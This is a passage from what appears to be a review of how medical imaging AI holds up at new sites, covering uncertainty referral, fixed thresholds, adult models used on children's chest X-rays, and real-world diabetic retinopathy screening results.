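| ResNet-50, India | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 with dropout, India | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| REMEDIS, India | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The ResNet-50's AUROC in India fell from 0.94 with no referral to 0.91 with half the cases referred and 0.82 with 70% referred. Band and colleagues used the same network design and the same two collections but found a much larger fall, to 0.554 with 70% referred. The size of the fall seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

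"Catastrophic" describes the AUROC at high referral rates better than it describes the accuracy. In India, the ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 0.90 over the curve, compared with 0.86 with no referral, so on average the retained cases contained fewer errors than a random selection would have. Referral cut the average error rate there from 14% to 10%, a reduction of about 29%, whereas the same amount of specialist work in its original setting cut it from 11% to 5%, or about 55%.

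Srivastava and colleagues' plots of entropy and logits show that most of the confident errors in India were false alarms, while missed disease tended to have high entropy. If the clinic sends every positive patient for examination, these false alarms cause wasted appointments rather than untreated disease. The largest drops also come at referral rates above 70%, where a clinic would save little work. A clinic that could refer only 20% or 30% of its cases might never encounter these drops. Still, referring more cases does not necessarily make the remaining results safer.

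### Dropout and pretraining did not prevent it

Srivastava and colleagues tried two well-known remedies. With Monte Carlo dropout, the ResNet-50 had a higher AUROC in India than the plain network when no cases were referred, but its AUROC dropped steeply once more than 10% of cases were referred. Its referral-curve area was 0.86, no better than the plain network's.

The other remedy was REMEDIS, a training procedure that Azizi and colleagues published in 2023 to help medical image models work at new hospitals. It has three steps:

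1. Start with a network already trained on millions of everyday photographs.
2. Train it further on unlabelled medical images. The network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same image, and different descriptions to different images.
3. Train it on labelled images from the home site.

The procedure allows for more training on labelled images from the new site, but Srivastava and colleagues left this out. They did include unlabelled Indian photographs in the second step. The network's AUROC in India was 0.95 with no referral, but the area under its referral curve was 0.82, the lowest in the table. Adding dropout to REMEDIS did not prevent the sharp fall.

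The second step may even have made things worse. It rewards a network for telling images apart by any feature, including contrast and resolution, which differ between the two collections. Using a summary of the network's internal description of a photograph, a simple classifier could identify which collection it came from 63% of the time before this step and 74% of the time afterwards.

The preprint's main comparison covered ten methods, all built on the vision transformer, a newer type of network. For eight of them, the curve rose and then fell. The exceptions were split referral, which ranks positive and negative predictions separately, and domain-adversarial training, which discourages a network from using features that differ between sites.

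Sorting by uncertainty can also fail with more recent pretrained networks. Mardhani's RETFound model, trained on APTOS, still missed 519 diseased cases in the DDR collection after it referred the most uncertain 20% of cases. Its miss rate for diseased cases rose from 73% before referral to 78% among the cases it kept, because referral removed so many other diseased cases. For a model whose last layer was trained on DDR, referring the same share reduced missed cases from 129 to 72 and the miss rate from 15% to 10%.

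This failure differs from the one in India. The transferred model had an AUROC of only 0.58, so a simple test without referral would have exposed the problem. Its confident errors were mostly missed disease, while those in India were mostly false alarms. A clinic can't assume that confident errors at a new site will be false alarms, which are less harmful. Mardhani's result shows that such a failure is possible, but it comes from one model and one external collection, so it can't establish how common the failure is.

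### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar experiment with chest X-rays. They trained on 191,027 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested on 22,325 from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Both are general hospital collections made up mainly of adults, so they can't show how referral would work for children.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of five findings: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). An X-ray counted as negative only if it showed none of the five. This makes the task easier than in a hospital, where a classifier for consolidation must also handle patients who have only an effusion.

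The table gives referral-curve areas for the baseline, a vision transformer with none of the remedies.

| Finding | AUROC area | Balanced accuracy area | Did the curve fall at higher referral rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.776 | 0.730 | No clear failure |
| Consolidation | 0.750 | 0.660 | Yes |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.909 | 0.744 | Yes |
| Pleural effusion | 0.877 | 0.834 | Yes |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.869 | 0.802 | No clear failure |
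| Average of the five | 0.836 | 0.754 | |

Over the whole curve, referral brought almost no benefit compared with no referral, which had an average AUROC of 0.823 and an average balanced accuracy of 0.730. The clearest failure was consolidation, where AUROC and balanced accuracy both fell after the referral rate passed about 25%, which is within the range a hospital might use.

Neither the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) nor calibration showed which findings failed. Oedema had the highest AUROC of the five findings and failed, while atelectasis had one of the lowest and did not. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was largest for consolidation (0.31) and smallest for effusion (0.12), and both failed.

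Dropout and REMEDIS did not fix the problem here either. Dropout raised the AUROC area for cardiomegaly from 0.869 to 0.900 but lowered it for consolidation from 0.750 to 0.702. REMEDIS improved results for atelectasis but worsened them for oedema. On average, both methods scored slightly below the baseline.

### Labels and prevalence in the chest X-ray test

Different programs extracted the labels for the CheXpert training images and for ChestX-ray14 from radiologists' written reports, so the two hospitals' labels can differ as well as their images. Such programs make mistakes, and two programs can use different criteria for what counts as a finding. When a model's confident prediction contradicts a label, the label may be wrong.

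The home-site test had better labels because radiologists labelled its 518 images by hand, while software labelled the images from the new site. The baseline's average AUROC was 0.983 at the home site and 0.836 at the new one. The difference in labelling may explain part of that gap. Relabelling a sample of the confident errors by hand would show how much.

Prevalence also fell, from between 46% and 59% of the training X-rays, depending on the finding, to between 2% and 12% in ChestX-ray14. A drop like this makes positive predictions much less reliable. Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence gives an X-ray a 90% probability of disease, which is odds of 9 to 1. At 5% prevalence, the odds of disease before looking at the image are 19 times lower, so the correct odds for the same X-ray are 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%.

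But prevalence alone cannot explain why the curves fell. If diseased X-rays looked the same at both hospitals, healthy ones did too, and only the proportions differed, an entropy cut-off would remove the same fraction of diseased cases at both hospitals, and the same fraction of healthy ones. The remaining cases would have the same AUROC and balanced accuracy, because neither measure depends on prevalence. The new hospital would reach that point at a different referral rate, but a curve that rises at the original hospital would still rise there. Since the curves did rise at the original hospital, something else must have changed, such as the images, the severity of the disease or the labels. Low prevalence also makes the right-hand end of the curve less certain. At a 95% referral rate, at most about 1,100 X-rays remain, and for a finding with 2% prevalence only about 20 of them might be positive.

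### Rejection rates in MIMIC-CXR and PadChest

The referral rate itself seems to change from one hospital to another. In a later study, *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) applied an entropy rule to three collections, including MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. The model rejected 1% to 3% of its predictions on MIMIC-CXR and 15% to 36% on PadChest.

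The thresholds, however, were not the same.

| Finding | MIMIC-CXR: entropy threshold | MIMIC-CXR: rejected | PadChest: entropy threshold | PadChest: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.66 | 2.9% | 0.58 | 15.5% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.69 | 3.0% | 0.62 | 36.0% |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.69 | 0.9% | 0.69 | 15.0% |
| Consolidation | 0.69 | 1.7% | 0.63 | 25.1% |

Aperstein and colleagues tried cut-offs between the 75th and 95th percentiles of the entropies of correctly classified training images. They chose the one that gave the highest AUROC on the accepted predictions without exceeding a limit on the rejection rate. For cardiomegaly, the resulting thresholds reject probabilities between about 0.27 and 0.73 on PadChest and between 0.37 and 0.63 on MIMIC-CXR. PadChest's wider band would reject more predictions even if the two hospitals' scores were identical.

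The oedema comparison may also be unfair, even though both thresholds round to 0.69. Entropy cannot exceed 0.693 nats, and near that maximum a small change in the threshold can greatly change which cases are rejected. A threshold that rounds to 0.69 could be as low as 0.685, which rejects probabilities from about 0.44 to 0.56, or high enough to reject nothing.

The rates are also hard to interpret for other reasons. The paper gives 10% as an example of the rejection limit and later 25% as the default, yet the rejection rate was 36% for effusion on PadChest and above 25% for all four findings on ChestX-ray14, the third collection. The published rates are for single findings, but the paper's rule sends an X-ray to a clinician only if the model is unsure about all four. On PadChest, that rule could send on at most 15% of X-rays, the lowest of the four rates. Aperstein and colleagues describe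 tests that hold out a whole collection, but they do not state that the published rates come from one. They list the lack of an explicit test of domain shift among their limitations.

The results on ChestX-ray14 are more informative because they resemble those of Srivastava and colleagues. Rejection lowered the AUROC for consolidation from 0.733 to 0.680, for effusion from 0.809 to 0.786 and for oedema from 0.691 to 0.679, but raised it for cardiomegaly from 0.687 to 0.709. The three findings that got worse are the same three whose curves failed in the earlier study, although the networks and training data were different. Both studies used the dataset's automatic labels, so the match could come from the labels as easily as from the images.

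## When a fixed threshold fails: children's chest X-rays

Positive referral depends on where a new site's scores fall relative to a fixed threshold, so it can fail more completely than sorting by uncertainty. In *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, Nazim-E-Alam (2026) trained a model to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays from Guangzhou, China, and fixed its operating threshold. The model found 95.1% of the pneumonia cases in Guangzhou, 6.2% in a collection from Bangladesh and none in a collection from Vietnam. Software designed for adults can also make mistakes on children's X-rays, but these are often false alarms, especially in the youngest children.

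### A pneumonia model in three countries

The public Guangzhou collection contains 5,856 radiographs. Nazim-E-Alam removed exact duplicates and used the remaining 5,824 for training, tuning and internal testing. The collection's official validation set has only 16 images, eight of them with pneumonia, according to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026). Eight cases are too few to set a threshold for 90% sensitivity, because each missed case lowers sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to set aside some training images for tuning.

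The model averaged three copies of DenseNet121, a widely used 121-layer image network. Each copy processed the whole radiograph and a second view focused on the lungs. Nazim-E-Alam then ran the model unchanged on 3,257 images from Bangladesh and 1,077 from *VinDr-PCXR*, a collection of scans from a major children's hospital in Vietnam, each labelled by an experienced radiologist.

| Test images | AUROC | Sensitivity, locked threshold | Sensitivity, lower home-site threshold |
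|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou (home) | 0.976 | 95.1% | – |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 6.2% | 69.0% |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0% | 15.9% |

In Bangladesh, the model ranked patients clearly worse than at home but far better than chance. At the locked threshold, it missed 15 of every 16 pneumonia cases. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would have seen a moderate decline. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), which compares ten models on images from six countries, criticises earlier studies for relying mainly on AUROC and similar measures.

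The figures for the lower threshold come from *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary by PYCAD, a company that builds medical imaging software. It also gives a specificity of 99.9% in Bangladesh at the locked threshold, where the model flagged almost no one, sick or healthy.

### Why the locked threshold was so fragile

Nazim-E-Alam looked for thresholds that caught at least 90% of the pneumonia cases among the Guangzhou tuning images, and chose the one with the highest specificity. According to PYCAD, this was a probability of 0.9999728. The corresponding logit is

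ln(0.9999728 / 0.0000272) ≈ 10.5,

so the model flagged a child only if it put the odds of pneumonia at about 36,800 to 1 or higher.

The threshold ended up there because the model gave at least 90% of the Guangzhou pneumonia cases used for tuning a score of 0.99997 or more. Raising the threshold removed false alarms without losing many cases, so the selection rule set it at the lower edge of the pneumonia scores. That left almost no margin for a change in the images. Suppose a child's X-ray would get a logit of 12 if taken on the home site's equipment and 9 if taken on another hospital's. The probability barely changes, from 0.999994 to 0.99988, but the model no longer flags the child. With a threshold at a logit of 4, it would have flagged the child both times.

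How far the threshold lies below the scores of most diseased patients matters, not how many nines it contains. Dividing every logit by ten would change the threshold to 0.74, but the model would still flag exactly the same children.

Uncertainty referral would also have missed many of these cases, because it refers only images with probabilities near one half. With an entropy cut-off of 0.325 nats, neither the fixed threshold nor uncertainty referral sends a child who scores between 0.9 and 0.99997 to a clinician.

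After seeing the failure, Nazim-E-Alam tried a lower threshold, also chosen using only Guangzhou images. Sensitivity rose to 69.0% in Bangladesh but only to 15.9% in Vietnam. The extreme original threshold therefore explains much of the failure in Bangladesh. In Vietnam, the pneumonia scores had fallen too far for even the lower threshold to catch most cases. Sensitivity also doesn't measure the extra false alarms caused by lowering the threshold.

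### Recalibration with 163 local labels

Nazim-E-Alam set aside 651 of the Bangladeshi images for adapting the model and kept the other 2,606 for testing. Platt recalibration (which rescales and shifts the logits to fit local diagnoses) with 163 labelled images, 5% of the whole collection, raised sensitivity further, to 88.3%. The AUROC stayed the same. Specificity, however, was only 47.9%, and the model flagged 78.5% of all images.

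These three figures reveal how common pneumonia was in the test images. If π is the prevalence, then

0.785 = 0.883π + 0.521(1 − π),

where 0.521 is the share of healthy children the model flags. This gives π = 0.73. Pneumonia is much rarer than that in most places where a clinic might screen children, so the same sensitivity and specificity would lead to very different results. The table compares the Bangladeshi test images with a clinic where 10% of children have pneumonia.

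| Per 1,000 children | 73% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 729 | 100 |
| Found | 644 | 88 |
| Missed | 85 | 12 |
| False alarms | 141 | 469 |
| All flagged | 785 | 557 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 16% |

At 10% prevalence, the clinic would have to examine 56% of the children, and five out of six flags would be wrong. At 73% prevalence, most flags are right, but negative results are unreliable because 85 of the 215 children the model clears in every 1,000, or 40%, have pneumonia. Recalibration restored the sensitivity but did not make the model useful for ruling out disease.

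The specificity is also uncertain. Nazim-E-Alam repeated the recalibration 200 times, each time with 163 labels. Sensitivity recovered consistently, but specificity varied widely. One likely reason is that a random sample of 163 images at this prevalence contains only about 44 images of healthy children. A clinic with 10% prevalence would have too few pneumonia cases instead, about 16 in 163 images.

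Retraining the network's last block of layers did not help either. According to PYCAD, Nazim-E-Alam tried this with 326 labels, and the AUROC was no better than with Platt recalibration on the same number of labels. A low AUROC limits what any new threshold can achieve, so the model's poorer ranking of cases in Bangladesh would have mattered even with plenty of labels.

### What changed between the countries

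Some difference in the children, the equipment or the labels, other than prevalence, must explain the result in Bangladesh. Guangzhou's collection is also 73% pneumonia, with 4,273 pneumonia images and 1,583 healthy ones, and a change in prevalence alone would not lower sensitivity or AUROC.

Nazim-E-Alam also checked whether the design of the network was to blame, using three variants that each started from the same random seed.

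| Variant | AUROC, Guangzhou | AUROC, Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 0.961 | 0.749 |
| Whole image and lung view | 0.977 | 0.766 |
| Both views, with a gate and MixStyle | 0.966 | 0.789 |

The gate is a learned weighting of the two views. MixStyle takes pairs of training images and blends features such as their contrast, so that the network relies on those features less. The variant with both lost 0.177 in AUROC, while the simplest network lost 0.212. The improvement is small, and each result comes from a single training run, so some of it may be due to chance.

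Another test hid parts of the image. The model's AUROC was 0.719 when it received only the background of the Bangladeshi radiographs and 0.667 when it received only the border. Something outside the lungs therefore differed between the pneumonia and healthy images, possibly a marker on the film, the exposure, or the way hospital staff position sick children. Such a feature is called a shortcut because a model can use it to predict the label without recognising the disease.

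The background result is close enough to the 0.798 for whole images to cast doubt on how much the model had learned about pneumonia, though it does not prove that the model relies on the background when the lungs are visible. Part of the AUROC in Bangladesh may come from features that images from another hospital would lack, so even 0.798 may overstate how well the model would perform there. Shortcuts can also arise when researchers assemble a collection, and *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* checks whether the label can be predicted from traces of how the Guangzhou files were made.

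### Adult software on German children

Lunit INSIGHT CXR is a commercial program for adult chest X-rays. It gives each finding, such as consolidation or an enlarged heart, a score from 0 to 100 and reports findings that score above 15. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran it on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14 at a university hospital in Freiburg, Germany. A radiologist found at least one relevant abnormality in 200 of the X-rays.

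The program's AUROC was 0.94. At the adult threshold, it flagged 175 of the 200 children with an abnormality and 134 of the 758 without one. It did much better than the Guangzhou model did in Bangladesh, although Lunit trained its program on adults and Nazim-E-Alam trained on children. The training data may explain part of the difference. Lunit used 262,445 radiographs from many parts of the world and different manufacturers' equipment, while the Guangzhou model's images all came from Guangzhou. Lunit appears among the authors' affiliations, but the paper states that the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.

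Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in these children, and found it at 44.5.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed children | False alarms | Children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (adult) | 87.5% | 82.3% | 25 | 134 | 309 |
| 44.5 (child) | 80.0% | 92.4% | 40 | 58 | 218 |

The higher threshold avoids 76 false alarms but misses 15 more children with an abnormality. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it makes the program safer for children, but that depends on how the hospital uses the program. If a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, fewer false alarms may be worth the additional missed cases. A hospital that uses the program to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads would probably prefer the adult threshold. The figures for the 44.5 threshold may also be slightly optimistic because Agarwal and colleagues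 chose and tested it on the same 958 children.

Most of the difficulty was with younger children. At the adult threshold, sensitivity was similar in both age groups, 88.1% at ages 2 to 6 and 86.2% at ages 7 to 14. But the program flagged 26% of the younger children who had no abnormality, compared with only about 10% of the older ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the cause is the thymus, a gland in the upper chest that is large in small children and can look like an enlarged heart or a mass. The program found all six cases of a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), but raised 71 false alarms for it.

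Results for other findings were uneven. The program detected 122 of 144 consolidations and both cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), but only 10 of 24 cases of atelectasis and 18 of 27 pleural effusions. A program can therefore have a high AUROC for "any abnormality" and still detect a particular finding poorly.

### Thresholds for each age and finding

*Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the same Lunit program at a Korean hospital and reached almost the opposite conclusion about its threshold. In 4,727 radiographs of patients under 19, the best thresholds were 11 for pneumothorax, 14 for consolidation, 15 for nodules and 6 for pleural effusion, all at or below the adult value.

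The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Agarwal and colleagues used one threshold for all findings, including enlarged heart and widened mediastinum, so a false positive on any of them could flag a healthy child. Shin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each finding and left out those two. They also included babies. A threshold that suits one of these tasks can be wrong for the other, even with the same software.

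Shin and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 for pneumothorax in children aged 2 or under, then checked it on 2,630 radiographs taken over the next three months.

| Pneumothorax, age 2 or under | Sensitivity at 15 | Sensitivity at 3 | Specificity at 15 | Specificity at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images used to choose the threshold | 50% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Later images | 40% | 60% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

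Lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 50% to 100% on the earlier images, but only from 40% to 60% on the later ones. The published sensitivities imply that the later images included only five cases of pneumothorax in this age group, so the lower threshold found three instead of two. About 1,350 of the later radiographs came from children this young, so finding the one extra case meant roughly 38 more false alarms. That might still be worthwhile because pneumothorax can be an emergency, but five cases are too few to set a threshold with confidence.

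In an earlier study at the hospital, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran the Lunit program on 2,273 children's radiographs. Its accuracy was 87.5% overall and 96.9% after they excluded enlarged hearts and children aged 2 or under. They considered the higher figure comparable to the 97% to 99% the manufacturer gives for adults. For pneumothorax, the program detected 66 of 67 cases across all ages, with a specificity of 99.6%.

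These results are among the best for adult software on children, and they suggest that it can help with specific findings in older children. However, the radiologist who provided the reference diagnoses could see the program's output, which may have increased agreement. Because healthy X-rays were common, the high accuracy is also a poor measure of how much disease the program missed. Its sensitivity for all findings was 67.2%, or 86.4% after the exclusions.

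Both Korean studies also include radiographs taken at the same hospital between March and May 2021, so they aren't independent evidence. Even so, sensitivity for consolidation was 63.9% in the first study and 87.3% in the second. The second study used a slightly later version of the program, more images and a new reading of the radiographs. Any of these could explain the difference, and a hospital would need to know which before relying on the higher figure.

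### Healthy hearts that look enlarged

A child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's. Radiologists measure this with the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A normal ratio is below 50% in adults but can be close to 60% in newborns. Shin and colleagues' 2022 paper shows a healthy three-month-old boy with a ratio of 50%. The Lunit program gave his X-ray a score of 56 for an enlarged heart, above its threshold of 15.

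Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, tested this problem with models of their own. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained four classifiers to detect enlarged hearts, each on a different collection made up mainly of adults. Two collections were American, one was Spanish and one was Vietnamese.
2. They set each classifier's threshold on images from its own collection, choosing the value with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.
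3. They ran the classifiers on healthy adults and on healthy Vietnamese children aged 10 or under, and counted the false alarms.

All four classifiers raised false alarms more often the younger the child was. The correlation between age and the false-positive rate, adjusted for differences between the classifiers, was −0.93. This correlation measures how consistent the pattern was, not how many children each classifier flagged. Among healthy adults, the false-positive rate did not vary consistently with age. The team published the study in *Nature Health* in April 2026. Cincinnati Children's reported in *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026) that children under two were the most likely to receive a false alarm.

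Children's X-rays often have lower contrast, partly because hospitals use less radiation. Erdman and colleagues therefore adjusted the images to match the contrast of adult X-rays, but the false alarms in young children remained. Anatomy is therefore a more likely explanation than contrast. A healthy baby's heart has the proportions that a classifier has learned to recognize as an enlarged heart in adults. The image is clear and the model may be confident, so uncertainty referral may not catch the mistake. A single new threshold for all children would not solve the problem either, because the normal proportions change as a child grows.

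The test included only healthy children, so it could not measure missed disease. In Freiburg, the Lunit program, which is designed for adults, raised 74 false alarms for an enlarged heart and missed 19 of 72 real cases.

### How often adult models fail on children

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained models to children without retraining. All but two reported worse performance, and the largest drops were in children aged 2 or under. The studies covered several kinds of scan and task. For detecting lung nodules, sensitivity was 68% to 100% in adults but 26% to 68% in children. Some studies shared the same patients, so the 20 results are not fully independent.

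Morton's *Can adult-based AI models apply to pediatric chest x-ray imaging?* describes an experiment in which George Morcos and colleagues ran an adult pneumonia model on the 5,856 Guangzhou images, all from children aged 1 to 5. The model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 68%, and 87% of its positive results were right. That 87% depends on the 73% prevalence of pneumonia in the collection. At 10% prevalence, only about 22% of the positive results would be right.

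One adult program did much worse with tuberculosis. Its sensitivity was as low as 19% when it was used to decide which children needed further tests for the disease, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*. Together with the Freiburg and Korean findings, the results range from nearly perfect detection of pneumothorax to missing four in five children with tuberculosis. A program's success in adults is therefore weak evidence that it will detect a particular finding in a particular age group.

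### Few children in the training data

Developers have few public images of children for training or testing models. The *Nature Health* study reviewed 203 public collections of medical images. AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets* reports that a third of them gave no information about age. In the 135 with usable ages, 6,026 of 512,608 patients were children, or 1.2%. By comparison, children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in the United States. The collections contained 128 X-rays of adults for every X-ray of a child.

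The large chest X-ray collections contain few images of children. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, put the share below 1% in ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, below 2% in CheXpert and at about 3% in PadChest. Developers who train on these collections may not notice a problem with children, because a model could misclassify every child's image with little effect on its overall accuracy. Missing ages make this worse because nobody can then calculate the results for children separately.

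Regulatory approval does not always mean that a device has been validated on children. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI medical devices labelled for use in children in 2024. Only 28 had documented validation data that included children, 22 had been validated only on adults, and the other 99 had no validation information.

More images of children would help, but a model trained on children can still fail at another hospital, as the Guangzhou model did. CAD4Kids, a program that South African clinicians and Dutch engineers developed for children, detected pneumonia with 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity at a large hospital. Its performance differed between groups of patients, such as children who had been exposed to HIV and those who had not.

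## Retinal screening at other clinics: refused images, missed disease and unneeded referrals

Screening clinics refer patients whose photographs the software cannot grade as well as those it flags for disease. A high referral rate can therefore come from unreadable photographs, from false positives, or from a population that has more disease. If u is the share of patients with unreadable photographs and the alert rate is the share of the others whom the software flags,

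referral rate = u + (1 − u) × alert rate.

The table shows three imaginary clinics that each refer about 31% of patients. Sensitivity is 90% in all three. Specificity is 95% except in the clinic with many false positives, where it is 78%. Prevalence is 10% except in the clinic with more disease, where it is 28%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Poor photographs | Many false positives | More disease |
|---|---|---|---|
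| Unreadable photographs | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 72 | 87 | 244 |
| Wrongly flagged | 36 | 192 | 35 |
| All referred | 308 | 309 | 309 |

Retaking photographs would help the clinic where 200 are unreadable but would barely change the other two. A higher operating threshold would reduce false positives, but in the clinic with more disease it would mostly cause missed cases. A clinic can tell which situation it is in only if it records the reason for each referral and has someone check a sample of the flagged photographs.

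### Refused photographs in Thailand

Nurses in Thailand's screening programme photographed patients' eyes and sent most of the pictures in batches to an ophthalmologist, whose results typically came back in one to two weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the software in 11 clinics.

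Google's software refused more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones to avoid unreliable diagnoses. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. By comparison, IDx-DR rejected under 4% of participants in its trial because of image quality.

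Patients with refused images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Some nurses believed that the refused photographs showed no disease, and they lost time retaking or editing them. The software also had to upload every image, and one nurse reported that a slow connection had limited her clinic to 10 patients in two hours. Testing the software's accuracy on stored photographs would not reveal any of these problems.

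*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later Thai study, reported good accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy. The regional retina specialists who checked the same photographs had a similar specificity but a lower sensitivity of 84.8%.

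The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients. That figure includes referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many were for disease. The study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph, which probably made unreadable images less common than in ordinary practice.

### The same software in India

Google's software has since screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked one photograph per patient from a random sample of 4,537 of these patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

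Among readable photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as having only moderate disease, but moderate disease also leads to referral, so every patient with severe or proliferative disease was still referred. This is strong evidence that a retinal classifier can work across many clinics and several cameras. However, the developers had trained it partly on photographs from Indian hospitals, so this was not a test at an entirely new site, unlike the benchmark in which American-trained networks failed on Indian photographs. The sample also included only photographs on which the graders reached a consensus, and the authors' affiliations include Google and its sister company Verily.

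The software still refused 947 of the 4,537 photographs (20.9%) as unreadable, while the ophthalmologists could not grade 596 (13.1%). At least 351 of the refused photographs were therefore good enough for a clinician to grade. The software graded another 674 as showing moderate or worse retinopathy, so it referred more patients for refused photographs than for retinopathy.

The software refused 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that cataracts and pupils that did not open fully may explain the difference. A clinic's referral rate could rise when it starts serving older patients, even if retinopathy is no more common among them.

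Accuracy summaries often leave out unreadable photographs. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a review of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%, but only among gradable images. The type of camera and the country's income level explained part of the variation between studies.

### Two veterans' hospitals in the United States

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021), the largest early comparison of commercial systems, tested seven of them on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 American veterans. The photographs came from hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta and were taken between 2006 and 2018. These hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, even mild, and those whose photographs their graders cannot read.

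| Share of screening visits | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable photographs | 16.2% | 2.5% |
| Any retinopathy | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Needing referral | 29.9% | 14.8% |

Twice as many patients needed referral in Seattle as in Atlanta, but about nine-tenths of the difference came from unreadable photographs. Retinopathy was only slightly more common in Seattle, and severe disease was rarer. Lee and colleagues describe the figures in the bottom row as the prevalence of retinopathy, which makes the disease look twice as common in Seattle.

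Atlanta's staff dilated every patient's pupils, while Seattle's did not do so routinely. Atlanta also trained its technicians extensively and had them retake poor photographs. These practices probably explain most of the gap in image quality, although the two groups of patients differed in other ways.

The seven systems had sensitivities from 51% to 86% and specificities from 60% to 84%. The hospital's graders had marked patients for referral if they had disease or if their photographs were unreadable, so some of the patients the systems "missed" had unreadable photographs rather than known disease. For a fairer comparison, specialists regraded 735 visits without seeing the original grades. Against the specialists' grades, the hospital's graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Only one system matched them on both measures. Two others reached a sensitivity of 93% but had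 more false positives.

The worst result was for proliferative disease, the most advanced stage. One system caught 74.4% of these cases, missing 11 of 43, while the hospital's graders missed none. All seven systems were already in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval. Lee and colleagues had promised the companies anonymity, so a hospital could not tell from the paper which product had missed these cases. Even with that promise, only five of the 23 companies they invited took part.

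### Eight systems on the same patients in London

In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight named systems on the same photographs, which came from every screening visit in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. None of the developers had trained their systems on these photographs. The analysis covered 201,438 visits by 126,365 people.

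| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Flagged without referable disease | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
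| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

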